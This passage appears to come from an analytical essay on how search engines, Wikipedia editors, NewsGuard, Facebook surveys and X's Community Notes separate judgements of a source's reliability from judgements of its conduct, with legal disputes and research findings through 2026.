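Even so, a search engine could publish what it is trying to measure, where its data come from, which hard-to-fake signals it uses and which sites it treats as exceptions, and hide only the clues that expose spammers but that they could easily change. Cofone and Strandburg suggest a reason why companies don't do this. Designers have their own interests, and can respond to gaming either by finding better signals or by keeping the existing ones secret. Secrecy is presumably cheaper for the company, while the harm falls largely on people who can't check the decisions.

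### What outsiders have learned about Google's rules

In November 2019 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of Google's search results, based on more than a hundred interviews and its own test searches. It reported that Google had changed its algorithms in ways that favoured large businesses over small ones, and that in at least one case it had made changes on behalf of eBay, a major advertiser. The Journal also reported that engineers adjusted features such as search suggestions behind the scenes, and that Google kept blacklists beyond those it used against spam or to comply with the law.

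Google replied that the article relied on old, incomplete anecdotes and gave a false impression of how the company improves search. It also said that it rigorously tests every change before launch. The test searches could show what Google displayed, but not why, and the claims about motive came mostly from people readers couldn't question. If the claim about eBay is true, it shows a commercial preference. That would be a serious departure from neutrality, but not a judgement that eBay is more truthful than its rivals.

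In May 2024 two search consultants, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, publicised about 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation that had been left publicly accessible, apparently by accident. The documents describe some 14,000 attributes, items of data that Google's systems can store about web pages, sites and links. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from out-of-context, outdated or incomplete information.

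The documents give the names of these attributes and often a short description, but not how much weight each has in ranking or, in most cases, whether Google still used it. Commentators supplied much of the rest:

| What the documents contain | What commentators inferred |
|---|---|
| An attribute called "siteAuthority" | Google ranks whole sites by authority, although its staff had denied using such a score |
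| An attribute for a site's age, with a note about holding back fresh spam | Google holds back new sites in general |
| Attributes marking sites as authorities on elections or COVID-19 | Google keeps lists of approved sites for these subjects |

The inference about elections and COVID-19 is plausible, and it matters most here. If somebody at Google chose those sites for their accuracy, the attributes record reliability judgements. But the attributes might instead mark official bodies, such as election offices and health departments. An election office would then qualify because it is an official body, even if it had published the wrong polling date. We can't tell from the names which reading is right.

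The leak also shows that secrecy is an unreliable defence, as Hardt and colleagues had warned. In principle, researchers could check whether spammers gained from the leak by comparing the attributes it revealed with ones that were already public. But they would have trouble separating the leak's effect from that of the changes Google made in 2024, including its new rule on site reputation.

### How the law treats the conflict

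The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 is a compromise between disclosure and secrecy. Article 5 requires search engines to publish a plain description of the main ranking parameters and their relative importance. They don't have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. A vague fear of gaming therefore shouldn't be enough to justify withholding a main parameter. But a small hidden adjustment might never count as a main parameter, however much it matters to the forty sites it affects.

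In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, largely because newer laws on digital services and markets overlap with much of it. Article 5 stays in force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to the repeal.

In the United States, the issue arose in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. On 2 September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but limited its conduct, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains. Google must share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, and a technical committee will monitor its compliance, according to the consultancy FGS Global. The court worked out the details in its *Memorandum Opinion*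 (2025), issued on 5 December.

The court's data-sharing order leaves out much of what Google knows about a page's quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute complains in a commentary that competitors will get only a single snapshot of the index, with no signals of popularity and none of freshness beyond the time of Google's last visit. But the shared data do include a spam score for each page. When Google asked the court in January 2026 to suspend the order during its appeal, it argued that fighting spam depends on obscurity and that spammers could benefit if the scores leaked.

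Someone with enough spam scores can often reconstruct the rule that produced them. Prosper's simulated borrowers recovered about half of the accuracy lost to secrecy once each had seen a few thousand decisions, and Google's index contains vastly more pages than that, so Google's worry is reasonable. The order limits the risk by giving the scores only to competitors, so a site's owner still can't find out why Google scored it badly.

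The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to hand over any data, because the committee hadn't settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards. Google is asking the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, and wants AI companies such as OpenAI denied the data even if the ruling stands. Perlman's *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (2026) reports that the government's brief defends the ruling and asks the court to consider stopping Google from paying to be the default search engine. Google filed its final brief on 19 October, according to Koenig's *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win* (2026). Both sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

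### What a confidential audit could find

A company could also show its rules to an independent auditor, who would keep them secret and publish only a verdict. Spammers would learn little, and the public would get some assurance. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest search engines to pay for yearly independent audits, but these check whether the company meets its duties under that law, not whether its ranking is neutral between sources.

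Checking that a rule applies evenly is fairly easy for someone with full access. The auditor could take a private copy of the system, swap the names of two sites throughout the data and see whether their scores swap too. A rule that relied on a hidden list of forty diet sites would fail this test. She could also check whether sites with the same pattern of links get the same penalty.

Showing that the rule contains no reliability judgements is much harder. The auditor could build pairs of test sites with identical links and nearly identical text, except that one page says raw food cures diabetes and the other says it doesn't. She doesn't need to know which is true, because a rule about conduct should penalise both or neither. If she tries 300 varied pairs and finds no difference, she can be 95% confident that the rule would treat fewer than 1% of such pairs differently. This result applies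 only to pairs like hers and to the version of the system she tested. It covers penalties that staff impose by hand only if they review her sites without knowing they are tests.

A system can pass all these tests and still reflect its designers' opinions of particular sites. If two rules detect bought links equally often, engineers may keep the one that spares the sites they believe. That rule needn't use a site's name or its claims, so an auditor who examined only that rule would find nothing wrong.

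To discover this, the auditor would need to know which rules the engineers rejected and why. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that disclosing an algorithm's variables and weights isn't enough without information about the data that trained it. Disclosure should also cover the data that engineers use to choose between algorithms. The auditor could show a second team only how well each of both rules catches bought links. Since they catch them equally well, the team would have no basis for preferring either, and the company would have to explain its choice.

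Some of this evidence is already public for Google. The company hires thousands of people to rate samples of search results, and uses their ratings to judge whether proposed changes to its algorithm are improvements. It says the ratings don't directly affect any page's rank. But in its published instructions, it tells raters to consider how trustworthy a page is, and to give very low ratings to pages with harmful claims that contradict well-established expert consensus. Judgements of reliability therefore influence which rules Google adopts, including rules that don't refer to reliability.

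## Blacklists of sources

A blacklist applies someone's opinion of a source directly to that source, whereas Google's raters only influence which rules Google chooses. The English Wikipedia is a good place to see whether such opinions are about conduct or reliability, because its editors keep a separate list for each and argue about both in public.

### Wikipedia's two lists

If a Wikipedia editor tries to save a link to a site on the spam blacklist, the software shows an error message and refuses the edit. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes the blacklist as a separate mechanism, which editors usually reserve for spam. Anyone can propose adding or removing a site, and an administrator (a volunteer with extra technical powers) decides. The main evidence is the public record of edits. If one account added links to the same hotel-booking site to forty articles in an afternoon, an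 administrator can see that without checking whether the site's prices are right.

However, an enthusiastic reader may have added the links, or a rival may have added them to get the site blocked. An accurate site can therefore be blacklisted through no fault of its owner.

The perennial sources list, which editors began in 2018, covers sources they kept arguing about. Its main ratings are:

| Rating | What editors may do | Examples |
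|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it normally | CNN, the *Wall Street Journal*, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | Decide case by case | *National Review*, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it | *The Federalist*, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Cite it only in narrow cases, such as for uncontroversial facts about itself | The *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, The Grayzone |

To deprecate a source, an editor opens a "request for comment", a public discussion on a noticeboard about sources. Others bring evidence, such as invented stories or errors that the source never corrected. Someone then sums up the consensus, which is supposed to depend on the arguments as well as the number of people on each side. Editors can later upgrade the source in the same way. According to Wikipedia's list *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, editors should update an entry when a later discussion reaches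 a different consensus based on new evidence or arguments.

Deprecation is formally milder than blacklisting, because the software still lets editors cite a deprecated source. Under Wikipedia's perennial sources list, for example, they may cite Occupy Democrats, a deprecated left-wing site, for its opinions but not for facts. In practice the difference is smaller. In a December 2021 dispute on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 365* (2021), one editor saw no need for a deprecated source when reliable ones supported the same claim, while another objected that "deprecated" didn't mean "removed on sight". After editors deprecate or blacklist a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it falls by more than two thirds.

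### The Daily Mail

In February 2017 editors banned most uses of the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, which became the first deprecated source. Fewer than a hundred people took part in the decision. Supporters of the ban cited the paper's reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents said that it was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past.

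The *Mail* contested the decision, and *The Times* suspected in an editorial that Wikipedia's editors cared less about accuracy than about their dislike of the *Mail*'s opinions. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, defended the editors, saying that the *Mail* had mastered clickbait and ran untrue stories.

Nobody had accused the *Mail* of spamming Wikipedia, so the decision against it was openly a judgement of reliability. Not all of the grounds concern truth, since an accurate story can have a sensational headline. It is hard to rule out that individual voters objected to the paper's opinions, but that doesn't explain the list very well. Editors rate *The Times* and *The Daily Telegraph*, both to the right of centre, as generally reliable, and have deprecated the *Daily Star*, a tabloid better known for celebrities than for politics.

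The objection that the *Mail* was good on some subjects seems stronger to me. A single rating applies to both its football results and its health scares. Editors have since rated other sources by subject. They consider the *New York Post* marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They didn't do this for the *Mail*, but reaffirmed the decision in 2018 and deprecated its sister paper, *The Mail on Sunday*, in 2020.

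### When conduct and reliability get mixed up

Editors don't always keep the two grounds apart, and some sites are on the spam blacklist for reasons other than spamming. Healthline, a health website, is there because editors think it published misinformation. That is a judgement about reliability, but it carries the harsher penalty meant for spammers. Its sister site The Points Guy is there because of its relationship with the credit-card companies it writes about, a conflict of interest that may or may not have made its articles wrong.

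Wikipedia's editors have treated a site's conduct as evidence about its reliability. In 2023 they downgraded CNET, a technology site, after learning that it was using AI to write articles, which contained factual errors and links that earned CNET commission. They then began to worry about other sites belonging to its owner, Red Ventures, and in 2024 discussed all of them together. Judging a site by its owner may be sensible, since the same managers set the standards for all of the owner's sites, but it means a site's rating can fall before anyone has found a mistake in it.

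In the case of Archive.today, both grounds were present from the start. The site stores copies of web pages, and Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to it when editors blacklisted it in February 2026. It had attacked another website by flooding it with traffic, and it had altered some of its stored copies. The attack was misconduct unrelated to the accuracy of the copies. Altering copies was also misconduct, but it defeats the purpose of citing an archive, which is to show what a page used to say.

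Other entries combine grounds that would need quite different evidence. When editors deprecated The Unz Review in 2021, they cited racist, antisemitic and pseudoscientific content, and Wikipedia's perennial sources list also mentions many apparent copyright violations. Of these grounds, only pseudoscience is plainly about whether what the site publishes is true.

Mixing also happens when editors judge sources in groups. In 2019, Wikipedia editors deprecated a batch of sites associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the broadcaster 112 Ukraine. Someone later pointed out that nobody had discussed 112 Ukraine itself before a request to blacklist it, and editors corrected the mistake only because that person noticed it. Wikipedia's perennial sources list records that they discussed the broadcaster again in 2020 and reached a rough consensus that it was generally unreliable,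 which is a lower level of sanction than deprecation.

### Whether the list reflects the editors' politics

In 2019 editors deprecated The Epoch Times, One America News Network, The Daily Caller and The Gateway Pundit, all of which supported Donald Trump. Conservatives took this as proof that Wikipedia leans left. In 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group, described the whole list as a blacklist biased against conservative outlets.

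In September 2025, Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, published nine proposals for reforming the encyclopedia. He wanted it to abolish source blacklists, allow competing articles on the same subject and have its most powerful editors reveal who they are. Editors would be able to cite unreliable sources while telling readers that others doubt them. This would make the encyclopedia more even-handed between camps, but it would also let fabricated stories in more easily and leave readers to judge sources they may know nothing about.

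A month earlier, two Republican committee leaders in the US House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, had opened an inquiry into conduct on Wikipedia. They were mostly interested in organised attempts to manipulate articles, including by foreign governments, and wanted information about accounts that Wikipedia had disciplined. Senator Ted Cruz raised Wikipedia's source ratings in a separate letter that October.

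Wikipedia's defenders reply that the discussions are public, so anyone can read the evidence and see why a source lost its status. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, says it doesn't intervene in how volunteers classify sources. Stephen Harrison, who covers Wikipedia for *Slate*, wrote in 2025 that the community tends to consider these decisions carefully. Critics answer that readers still don't know who the editors are.

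In late September 2026 the list still had its deprecated and blacklisted categories, so Sanger's proposal hadn't succeeded. Neither congressional inquiry seems to have led to published findings by early October. Editors had also deprecated Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, so they were now judging a competitor.

Left-wing sources are on the list too. Editors have deprecated Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News, and consider Daily Kos generally unreliable. But a few examples on each side can't settle whether the list is fair. Suppose there are 100 right-leaning and 100 left-leaning sites, and editors deprecate 40 of the first and 20 of the second. Those totals could come from applying one standard to every site, if more of the right-leaning sites are bad. They could also come from bias, if 30 sites on each side deserve deprecation and the editors were too strict with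 the right and too lenient with the left.

Research that uses expert ratings has the same problem. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* found that people on right-leaning social media platforms share more low-rated news. This difference could come from the platforms themselves or from a bias in the ratings.

A better test would compare left- and right-leaning sites that only just escaped deprecation. A researcher could remove the sites' names from a random sample of their articles and have fact-checkers count the errors. If the left-leaning sites made ten errors per hundred articles and the right-leaning ones five, editors would seem to be holding the right to a stricter standard. The fact-checkers might recognise a site's politics from the text, but they would be judging particular claims, so dislike of the outlet would have less influence.

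Other evidence suggests that the outcome depends partly on who edits. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, which English editors deprecate. In 2022 an EU task force reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions cited pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted. The English editors may well be right about these sites, but these cases show that the same procedure can produce different results in different communities.

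The list may also change the community that votes on it. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that Wikipedia took sides on contested subjects by classifying sources, and that some editors more sympathetic to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism left as a result. Suppose 60 of 100 editors favour a strict policy and 40 oppose it. If half the opponents leave, support rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind.

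### How NewsGuard scores a site

Companies that don't want to hold such debates can buy ratings. NewsGuard, founded in 2018 by the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, employs journalists to rate thousands of news sites. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026), it sells the ratings to advertisers, consumers and AI developers.

A site gets points for meeting each of nine criteria, which *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) lists and for which Burdisso and colleagues give most of the weights:

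| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't repeatedly publish false content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Regularly corrects or clarifies errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising, reveals who is in charge, and gives information about its writers | 17.5 together |

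Researchers usually treat a score below 60 as unreliable. A site that repeatedly publishes falsehoods but meets every other criterion would score 78, though in practice it would probably also fail on responsible reporting, corrections and headlines, and so score 37.5. An anonymous hobbyist who never publishes anything false, but discloses nothing, doesn't label his ads, corrects nothing and mixes news with opinion, would score 50. He could raise that to 75 through disclosure and labelling, without changing his reporting. So the score combines a judgement of reliability with one about whether a site behaves like a professional newsroom.

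NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical, but somebody still has to decide what counts as false and how often is "repeatedly". In 2022 it gave Consortium News, a left-wing site, 47.5 points, citing false claims about the war in Ukraine among other things. The site's publisher sued for defamation and complained that NewsGuard had flagged more than 20,000 articles and videos after reviewing five. Reason's *Federal Judge Tosses Defamation Lawsuit Against NewsGuard* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed the case and that other raters disagreed about the site. Media Bias/Fact Check called it "mostly factual", while Ad Fontes Media found it unreliable.

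The best-known complaints come from the right. NewsGuard gave Newsmax, a television network friendly to Trump, a score of 20. A spokesman quoted in WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) said that Brill had started NewsGuard to deprive conservative media of advertising. Newsmax's *Megamergers Omnicom, IPG Mum About NewsGuard Bias* (2025) cites three annual studies in which the Media Research Center found that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets significantly higher than conservative ones. As with Wikipedia, an average difference doesn't show where NewsGuard sets its standard. Individual scores also don't always favor liberal outlets. Truthdig's *Trump’s FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* relays figures from a *Wall Street Journal* editorial in which *National Review* (92.5) scored higher than CNN (80), and Fox News (69.5) higher than MS NOW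 (49.5), a liberal network.

### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records, including those on its methods and communications. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media.

The FTC also acted against NewsGuard's potential customers. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival IPG, the FTC required that Omnicom not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint unless an individual client expressly asks it to (FTC, 2025). NewsGuard says this effectively stops Omnicom from using its ratings. It sued the FTC on 6 February 2026, alleging retaliation for protected speech. The FTC called the accusations "untethered from both law and fact".

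In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand because a settlement with three more advertising companies (Dentsu, WPP and Publicis) had made the records unnecessary. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* quotes the settlement's terms, which bar the companies from steering advertising according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless a client asks. The FTC told the court that these conditions were materially identical to Omnicom's.

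The wording treats an opinion about whether a site publishes falsehoods as a viewpoint, like a political opinion. An agency would then need a client's instruction to avoid a site for inventing stories, just as it would to avoid one for supporting Trump. The FTC is concerned about coordination between agencies, which could hurt a publisher even if each agency's judgement was honest. But the rule restricts accurate ratings as much as biased ones.

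Judge Dabney Friedrich refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm, though it may ask again. NewsGuard appealed, and the FTC answered that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger terms had caused such harm (Perlman, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*, 2026). The appeal judges heard the case on 6 October 2026 and questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered (Perlman, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, 2026). They hadn't announced a ruling by the next day. Even if NewsGuard wins, the courts will have decided whether the government retaliated, not whether the ratings are fair.

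### How closely raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, covering 11,520 domains between them. Every pair of sets was positively correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, or from 0.32 to 0.90 when based only on the order of the sites. If ratings were mostly a matter of taste or politics, one might expect raters who work separately to disagree.

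The six sets are not fully independent. The Iffy index of unreliable sources takes its sites from those that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as having low credibility. Another set, a list of 4,767 domains compiled by Lasser and others, also draws on Media Bias/Fact Check, as *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) explains. Some weak correlations are artificial because Lin and colleagues gave full marks to every site missing from the Iffy index, including whatdoesitmean, which professional fact-checkers had given zero.

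It is also fairly easy to agree that Reuters is better than Infowars. Designers need more help with sources in the middle, where some of the published examples differ widely:

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Eight fact-checkers | Compiled list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
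| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The fact-checkers trusted Common Dreams, a left-wing site, less than Breitbart or Newsmax, while the other raters trusted it more than both. This counts against the idea that all raters favour the left in the same way. A designer who excluded every site below 0.55 would keep Common Dreams and Fox News under two of these sets of ratings and drop both under the other two. Raters differ even more in how many sites they would exclude. The fact-checkers scored 80% of the sites they rated below 0.60, compared with 29% for Ad Fontes, partly because the fact-checkers' 60 sites included many chosen for being dubious.

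Lin and colleagues also merged the sets into a single score for each site, leaving NewsGuard out of the published version at its request. Most sites were missing ratings from most raters, so a program estimated them. It produced several sets of estimates, and Lin and colleagues kept the one in which raters agreed most. This choice doesn't affect the original correlations, but it probably makes the merged data overstate how much the raters agreed. A single factor explained 68% of the variation in the merged data.

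Other comparisons have found similar agreement. NewsGuard and the compiled list had 1,677 domains in common, and their agreement on which were untrustworthy was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

### Shared truth or shared outlook

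Lin and colleagues think the agreement suggests that the differences between sites may be real. They concede that if all the raters share a bias, merging their ratings will not remove it.

One can see the problem by splitting a rating into three unrelated parts: the site's accuracy, how far its outlook matches that of the raters, and the individual rater's errors. Let A, L and E be how much each part varies between sites. The correlation between two raters is then

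(A + L)/(A + L + E)

If E is 19, the correlation between two raters' scores is 0.81 whether A is 60 and L is 21 or A is 21 and L is 60. This is the correlation found between NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. But the correlation between a rating and the site's actual accuracy is √(A/(A + L + E)), which is 0.77 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. Averaging many raters removes E, but raises these correlations only to 0.86 and 0.51.

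Partisans share outlooks. In *The relationship between political affiliation and beliefs about sources of “fake news”*, conservatives scored the *New York Times* 1.36 points higher than liberals did on a five-point scale for fake news. Two rating companies staffed by the same group would agree closely with each other. Professional raters could share something subtler than party, such as the belief that a trustworthy site has named authors and a corrections page.

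Agreement about sources is more informative when it holds across different groups of raters. Ad Fontes has at least three people rate each article, balanced between left, right and centre, and its scores for Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax are within 0.03 of Media Bias/Fact Check's. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* used two sets of ratings to test whether people who follow politicians and other public figures known for spreading falsehoods also share lower-quality news. The association between following such figures and the quality of news shared was −0.73 with fact-checkers' ratings and −0.54 with ratings from ordinary Americans, averaged so that Democrats and Republicans counted equally. Politics alone is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement between experts. But a politically balanced panel can still share other assumptions, such as that an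 unfamiliar site is a bad one.

Checking individual articles would measure accuracy more directly. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* reports that signals of credibility in a site's articles over time help predict the experts' rating of the site. This is some evidence that the ratings track what sites publish. The evidence would be stronger if the people or programs judging the articles had no information about which site had published them, and if the score being predicted didn't come from a rating company.

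Researchers already treat the merged scores as the truth. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses them to label sites shared on Telegram as unreliable (below 0.33), questionable or reliable (above 0.66), and trains a program to predict the labels. If the raters share a bias, the program will learn it along with whatever they got right, and learning it will raise the program's accuracy as measured against those labels.

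## Surveys and crowd ratings in place of the designer's judgement

If professional raters share a bias, a designer can ask the public instead. Facebook tried this in January 2018, when it chose to ask its users which news sources they trusted. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Facebook could make that decision itself, but that this was "not something we're comfortable with" (The Intercept, 2018). He said asking outside experts would take the decision out of Facebook's hands but probably wouldn't solve the problem of objectivity.

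### Facebook's two questions

According to Mosseri (2018), in *Helping Ensure News on Facebook Is From Trusted Sources*, Facebook asked a representative sample of its American users whether they recognised a website and how much they trusted it, with five answers from "entirely" to "not at all". Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed, wrote that publications with high scores might reach more people. He later added that the company had begun prioritising broadly trusted sources in India, Brazil and five European countries.

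Facebook still had to decide how to turn survey answers into scores, even though its staff didn't have to grade newspapers themselves. Nieman Lab (2018) quotes Mosseri's explanation that "broadly trusted" meant trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits, so an outlet that only its own readers trusted would score badly. Facebook also threw out answers from people who didn't recognise the site, whom Mosseri saw no point in asking.

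### Whether the public can tell good sources from bad

When a reporter asked the psychologist David Rand about the plan, he started listing reasons why it was a terrible idea, then realised that he could test it. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, describe two surveys, with 1,010 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 970 from the survey company Lucid. Participants rated 60 sites, which were mainstream outlets, "hyperpartisan" sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, or sites that publish invented stories. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives average scores from one of the surveys:

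| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Pennycook and Rand then gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight. With one exception, every mainstream outlet scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake news site, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

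This is better than most people expected, but two thirds of the sites came from the hyperpartisan and fake news groups, so much of the correlation could come from the gap between those sites and well-known outlets. The correlation doesn't show that the public could rank the *Chicago Tribune* against CNN, and MIT News reports that the method would probably be less useful for finding the very best sources.

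The choice of weights matters little to a designer who only wants to demote fringe sites, but it matters more to one who wants to rank major outlets. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, Fox News scores 2.8 and the average mainstream outlet 2.6. If 70% of the weight went to Democrats, Fox would fall to 2.64 and the mainstream average would rise to 2.72, reversing their order. The hyperpartisan sites would score 1.8 either way. Equal weights also suit a country with two main parties, but where there are six, somebody has to decide whether a party with 3% of the vote gets a sixth of the weight.

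### Sites that few people know

People tend to distrust sites they haven't heard of. Suppose 5% of people know an accurate site about diabetes research and rate it 4, while everyone else rates it 1.5. Its average is about 1.6, which is lower than the hyperpartisan sites scored. If the designer counts only people who know the site, as Facebook did, it scores 4. But then a fake news site with a few devoted readers can also score 4, and the survey would no longer distinguish the two.

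Pennycook and Rand found that throwing out answers from people who didn't know a site made the survey much less effective, because the people who know fake news sites are mostly people who like them. Keeping those answers excludes good small sites as well as bad ones, as Rand conceded in Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018). Facebook could give the answers partial weight, but it would have to decide how many good sites it was willing to lose to keep out a bad one. A designer faces the same choice between two kinds of error when setting a threshold for penalties.

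Rand's preferred solution was to show people a sample of a site's articles before they rate it. People could also rate individual articles instead of sites. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, examined 207 articles that Facebook had flagged for fact-checking, and found that small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people agreed closely with fact-checkers.

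All of this research uses fact-checkers as the standard. If Facebook kept the answers about unfamiliar sites because they brought the results closer to the fact-checkers' ratings, it would be letting experts decide which survey to run. Zuckerberg had rejected experts because they wouldn't solve the objectivity problem. The public would supply every score, but the experts' opinions would still shape the ranking, much as Google's quality raters influence which algorithms it adopts.

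### Why it helps to choose the raters

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and an attacker controls 100,000 of them. He wants to promote a site that honest users would rate 1.8 out of 5 on average. If anyone can vote and 5,000 honest users do, he can have all his accounts vote 5 and raise the average to 4.85. If the platform instead invites 1,000 accounts at random and they all answer, only about ten will be his, and the average will be about 1.83.

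An open vote favours whoever cares most about the result, including people paid to care. Wikipedia's open discussions about sources share this weakness to some extent. If raters are invited at random, an attacker's influence depends on his share of all accounts, and his enthusiasm helps him only if honest people ignore their invitations. If only one in ten honest users replies and all of the attacker's accounts do, his share of the answers rises from 1% to about 9%, and the site's average rises to 2.1. Random invitations also fail if he can create accounts without effort or expense, so the platform still needs to make accounts difficult or expensive to create.

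Real people might also lie to help their side. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, tested this on 984 Americans. They told half the participants that Facebook would receive the overall results and that the goal was to show trusted sites to more people, which gave those participants a reason to exaggerate.

Democrats' and Republicans' ratings moved only slightly further apart, and the movements roughly cancelled out. The correlation with fact-checkers' ratings was 0.88 among people who had been told about Facebook and 0.87 among the rest. For Republicans alone, it was 0.69 and 0.73 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

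However, the participants were answering a ten-minute survey from academics, and Epstein and colleagues accept that people might try harder if the platform itself were asking. The two sides' exaggerations also may not cancel out. Equal weighting stops either party from having more than half of the influence, but it doesn't correct the scores if only one party lies.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement between opponents

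Community Notes is a fact-checking system on X run with volunteers. Users write short notes on posts they think are misleading, usually with links to sources, and others rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system doesn't simply count these votes. Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems, and Meta has stopped using outside fact-checkers for its American users. Community Notes scores notes rather than publishers, but X has published its code and data, so researchers know far more about it than about Facebook's survey.

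The formula predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

- μ is the general tendency of users to rate notes as helpful.
- i(u), the rater intercept, is higher for users who are generous to notes in general.
- f(u) and f(n), the rater factor and the note factor, are positions on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides.
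- i(n), the note intercept, is the support that the other terms don't explain.

A computer looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The scale emerges from who agrees with whom and usually runs from left to right, although X doesn't ask anyone about their politics. To be shown, a note needs an intercept above 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

Take a simplified case in which μ is 0.17, as on X, all raters are equally generous, with intercepts of 0, and their factors are already known. Write i for the note's intercept and g for its factor. Using the penalties that Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report, the computer chooses i and g to minimise the sum, over all of the note's ratings, of

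(r − 0.17 − i − f·g)² + 0.15·i² + 0.03·g²

Two notes then get these scores:

| Ratings | Intercept | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 raters with factor 0.5, all "helpful" | 0.35 | 0.86 | Not shown |
| 10 raters with factor 0.5 and 10 with −0.5, of whom 8 on each side say "helpful" | 0.55 | 0 | Shown |

The first note has over six times as much support, and nobody objects to it. But a shared viewpoint could explain that support, and because the penalty is lower on factors than on intercepts, much of the support goes into the factor. Another 10,000 raters from the same camp wouldn't change this. The second note has equal support from both sides, which a viewpoint can't explain. The separate limit on the factor also helps. If the hundred raters were slightly less extreme, with factors of 0.4, the first note's intercept would be 0.43, and only its factor of 0.85 would keep it hidden.

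The formula doesn't depend on what a note says or on anyone's name, and X's staff don't have to decide whether a note is true. But people who disagree politically can still agree on something false. Suppose the raw-food diet has followers in both parties, and they write a note saying that people with type 1 diabetes don't need insulin. Thirty followers on the left and thirty on the right rate it as helpful. The formula treats them as opponents who agree, although they are all on the same side of the dispute the note is about.

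The formula could use more than one scale, but X uses only one because extra scales might pick up differences in humour or writing style, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gaming Consensus*.

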